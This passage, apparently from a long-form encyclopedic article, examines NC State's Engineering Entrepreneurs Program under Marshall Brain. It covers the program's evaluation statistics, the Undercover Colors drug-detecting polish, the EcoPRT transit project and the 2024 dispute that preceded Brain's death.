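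Freshmen and sophomores, who were important to Miller's original plan, cannot take any of the three courses. NC State Engineering's *An Entrepreneurial Education* (2015) already described the program as a two-semester track for seniors, so the change had happened by Brain's fourth year and may well have happened before he became director.

### Evaluations and alumni

The main evaluations of the program all predate Brain's time as director, and Miller helped write two of them. In *An Evaluation of the Engineering Entrepreneurs Program at North Carolina State University*, Brawner and Miller used interviews, surveys and university records to study the 159 students who took part in the first six semesters. They found that almost everyone who took the course stayed at the university.

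This is less impressive than it sounds, because students who entered in 1990 could take a course that began in 1993 only if they had already stayed for more than two years, and many of the students who were going to leave had presumably left by then. The survey answers were also mixed. Only 66 percent of freshmen and sophomores agreed that they had learned a lot from their senior leaders, and some teams left their younger members out of the work completely. Teams of friends or fraternity brothers seemed to do better than the others.

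Ohland, Zhang and colleagues made a better comparison in *A Longitudinal Study of Retention and Grade Performance* (2003). They matched 91 students who had joined the program as freshmen or sophomores between 1994 and 1999 one-to-one with nonparticipants of the same gender, ethnicity, entering year and engineering major, and with similar SAT scores. By fall 2000, 64 of the participants had graduated in engineering or were still studying it, compared with 46 of the nonparticipants.

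In 49 of the pairs, both students stayed or both left, so those pairs don't favor either group. The analysis used McNemar's test, which counts only the other 42. Only the participant stayed in 30 of these pairs and only the nonparticipant in 12, which gives a test statistic of (30 − 12)²/42, or 7.71. A split that uneven would rarely occur by chance (p = 0.005). The 95 percent confidence interval for the program's advantage was wide, from 6.5 to 33.1 percentage points.

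The evidence on grades is weaker. Participants averaged 3.08 and nonparticipants 2.83 in the 60 pairs with grades for both students. Ohland and colleagues tested only whether the program raised grades. The difference would have narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance in a two-sided test, which also checks whether the program lowered them.

The comparison matched students on SAT scores but not on motivation. The younger participants took the course on top of a full load, for a credit that did not count toward any requirement, so they were probably already more interested in engineering than their classmates. The result also has little relevance to the current program, which no longer takes freshmen or sophomores.

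In 2011 NC State publicized an internal study that found the program's alumni were 73 percent more likely than other engineering graduates to start a company and 23 percent more likely to have created new products and services. The announcement gave no sample size or underlying rates. If, for example, 5 percent of other graduates started companies, the figure for the program's alumni would be a little under 9 percent. Students who already wanted to start a company were also more likely to sign up, which may explain part of the difference.

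The alumni whom NC State names also predate Brain. Donnie Barnes, who graduated in 1995, was the first employee of the software company Red Hat and retired as a millionaire at 27. He gave the program $500,000 and credited it as the key to his success. Bill Nussey, who founded the email software company DaVinci Systems with Chris Evans, graduated in 1987, six years before the program existed. According to Ohland and colleagues, Miller started the program partly because he had watched two student entrepreneurs build a technology company. If these were Nussey and Evans, they were part of the reason he started it.

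### Brain as director

NC State has called Brain the program's second director, after Miller, but he was at least the third, because in 2011 the university announced Stephen Walsh, an engineer who had co-founded a technology company, as the second.

It is hard to tell what Brain changed. NC State praised him for trying to spread entrepreneurship teaching as widely as possible across the university, and Technician reported that his classes were popular, but neither credited him with a new course or a new way of running the teams. Miller was also responsible for much of what surrounded the program, including the campus-wide Entrepreneurship Initiative, a workshop called The Garage and the annual startup competition, eGames.

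Brain seems to have contributed mostly by teaching and mentoring. Miller thought Brain's business record and gift for explaining science made him "uniquely qualified" for the job. Brain also helped organize a startup weekend in 2012 and advised young companies outside the university. He mentored Parker Sexton, one of his later students, while Sexton was on a fellowship named after Miller that supports graduates trying to start a company.

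In October 2022 the university gave Brain its John S. Risley Entrepreneur of the Year award for 2021–2022, for helping engineering students learn to think like entrepreneurs and launch new ventures. NC State reported that he mentored hundreds of students a year and that his former students made up almost half of the winning teams at the previous year's eGames. This is the best available figure for Brain's own years, but the university did not give his students' share of the teams that entered, so it doesn't show whether they won more often than others.

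### Undercover Colors

Undercover Colors was the best-known company to come out of the program under Brain. Four materials science seniors, Tyler Confrey-Maloney, Stephen Gray, Tasso Von Windheim and Ankesh Madan, founded it. They wanted to make a clear nail polish that would change color on contact with a date rape drug, so that a woman could test her drink by stirring it with a finger.

The program had never taken students from their department, and they had to push to get in. As director, Brain presumably approved their admission, but NC State Engineering names Miller as an adviser to the team and does not mention Brain in its account of the company.

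The team won at eGames in spring 2014. The prize was $13,000 according to the university, but $11,250 according to SBS's *Nail polish that 'detects date-rape' drugs stirs a storm*. One of the judges became the students' first investor and then introduced them to others. All four students had job offers or places in graduate school, so Miller arranged a small stipend to keep the company going while it looked for money.

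News of the idea spread worldwide that August, well before the product was ready. Snopes' *Undercover Colors* found no evidence of an effective prototype and quoted critics who doubted that one was possible. Drug-testing coasters already on the market had changed color in response to some brands of mineral water. One test for the drug GHB detected only acidity, so wine or fruit juice would trigger it. There are hundreds of sedatives, and a polish that detected three or four of them could give false reassurance about the rest.

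The columnist Jessica Valenti argued instead that the polish made women responsible for avoiding rape, when the point should be to stop it. That objection would apply even if the polish worked perfectly. Confrey-Maloney called the product "one small part of a larger effort", and he and Gray volunteered weekly at a Raleigh organization for survivors of sexual assault and domestic violence.

By fall 2015 the company had seven full-time employees and several color-changing compounds, which it was testing in tubes before trying them on nails. Nailpro's *Date rape drug detecting polish* later reported that the company had raised $5.5 million and completed its research and development, but it never brought the polish to market.

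In December 2018 the company released the SipChip, a disposable test small enough to attach to a key fob. The user puts one drop of the drink on the chip and waits for lines to appear, as on a pregnancy test. Two lines mean the chip has detected none of the drugs it tests for, and one line means it has detected something. The company said the chip worked in more than 100 beverages. It said it dropped the polish because the chemistry was limited and customers wanted something accurate, portable and gender neutral.

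The skeptics had therefore been at least partly right about the chemistry. The company took more than four years after its eGames win to release a product, while the program gives students two semesters to design and prototype one. That schedule is more realistic for a product like Nicotrax's. Nicotrax, another of the program's companies, made a smart cigarette case and a phone app to help smokers quit.

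### EcoPRT

Brain's own venture at NC State was a transit system called EcoPRT, short for "ecological personal rapid transit". In fall 2013, he and Seth Hollar, who also taught in the program, found that they were both interested in traffic problems and began designing it. In personal rapid transit, small driverless cars take one or two people to their destination without stopping at the stations in between. Engineers have proposed such systems since the 1950s but have built very few.

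Brain and Hollar thought they could make one affordable by keeping the cars light. A heavy vehicle needs a strong track, and an elevated track makes up much of the cost. WRAL TechWire's *Triangle startup EcoPRT shows off vision for mass transit* (2014) gives their targets as $10,000 per car and $1 million per mile of track, compared with $50 million to $70 million per mile for light rail.

Brain called it "the world's first entrepreneurial transportation system". He expected fares to repay construction costs over time, without state or federal subsidies, and suggested that a shopping center could pay for its own branch line if it wanted more student customers. The partners estimated that a campus pilot would cost $3 million and talked to banks, sponsors and venture capitalists. NC State (2016) reported a $300,000 grant from the North Carolina Department of Transportation to build five cars.

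More than 50 students had worked on the project by the time the partners began building a test track. Brain told Technician that the bus between the university's two main libraries took about 18 minutes, not counting the wait, and that he wanted to cut the trip to three or four. He also predicted that people would stop driving cars within 10 years, "20 at the most", and the shorter estimate has already proved wrong.

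Hollar, Chase and five colleagues, including Brain, described the results of the grant in *Feasibility and Demonstration of Small Automated Vehicles as a Viable Transit Solution* (2019). For the pilot, they planned to run the cars on existing campus paths instead of the elevated track, at 10 to 20 miles an hour. The libraries are about two miles apart, so even at top speed the trip would take six minutes, not counting stops for pedestrians.

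The first car had followed a set route by itself and had separately stopped for traffic cones. The team was still working on getting it to do both at once, and had to repeat the route tests after changing the car's operating system. The second car still needed its outer shell, sensors and some of its wiring, and three more were under construction. The team planned to test the cars on a track, then in an empty parking lot and finally with passengers. In February 2019 it had not finished the track tests, and a new engineering building had taken the site meant for the passenger tests.

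The researchers also showed a car to 75 people on campus. Two-thirds were moderately or extremely concerned about the service's reliability, and just under half about its safety. When the researchers asked how EcoPRT might charge, 78 percent of those who answered chose "free" as one of the options. The campus buses were already free, a serious problem for a system that Brain had hoped to fund with fares.

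The cost-benefit analysis was much more favorable, putting the benefits over 31 years at $88 million and the costs at $20.5 million, a ratio of 4.3 to 1. About $45 million of the benefits came from a parking garage that the university would no longer have to build. Without this saving, the ratio falls to about 2.1 to 1. Most of the other benefits were the value of travelers' time, assuming that three-quarters of campus bus trips would switch to EcoPRT, which was optimistic for a service that had not yet carried a member of the public. Hollar and colleagues disclosed that Hollar and Brain had set up a company, EcoPRT Inc., to commercialize the technology under license from NC State.

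### The 2024 dispute and the program since

In August 2024 Brain disagreed with an administrator over a plan to use the program's meeting space for a new hire, and he filed several ethics complaints through the university's reporting system. In an account reported by Technician, Brain wrote that another engineering department then stopped recommending the program to its students, and that after he objected he learned he would face disciplinary action over his behavior.

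In early November an administrator told NC State colleagues that Brain would retire at the end of 2025. Brain wrote that he was not retiring and that the university had terminated him on October 29 in retaliation for his complaints. The university declined to comment on the allegations, so most of the published detail comes from Brain and people who supported him.

Technician (2025) returned to the dispute in April 2025 and confirmed through public records that the emails Brain had linked to were authentic. The newspaper added that "holes remain" in what is known about his dismissal and the administrators' conduct. The emails are good evidence of what people wrote, but whether the university retaliated depends on why it acted, and it had not publicly explained its reasons.

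Several professors told the newspaper that Brain's complaints sounded familiar, and one in the physics department wanted an open investigation by an outside consultant. Two others had taken their own retaliation claims to court, in cases that did not involve Brain. One lost on appeal in 2023, and the other settled in 2017.

Brain died by suicide on November 20, 2024. The College of Engineering published an obituary in December, in which Miller said that Brain "could have done anything he wanted" and that he was thankful Brain had chosen to teach. The university's entrepreneurship office published *Remembering and Honoring Marshall Brain* (2025) in March. A spokesperson told Technician that NC State follows a policy based on national guidance when communicating after a death in its community. The spokesperson's published statement did not address the dispute.

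NC State has since moved the program from its Office of Innovation and Entrepreneurship to the College of Engineering. The university's *Engineering Entrepreneurs Program Moves to College of Engineering* identifies Priya Gill as interim director. Gill joined the electrical and computer engineering faculty in 2024 from Texas Tech University, where she taught entrepreneurship and product development and mentored 11 startups.
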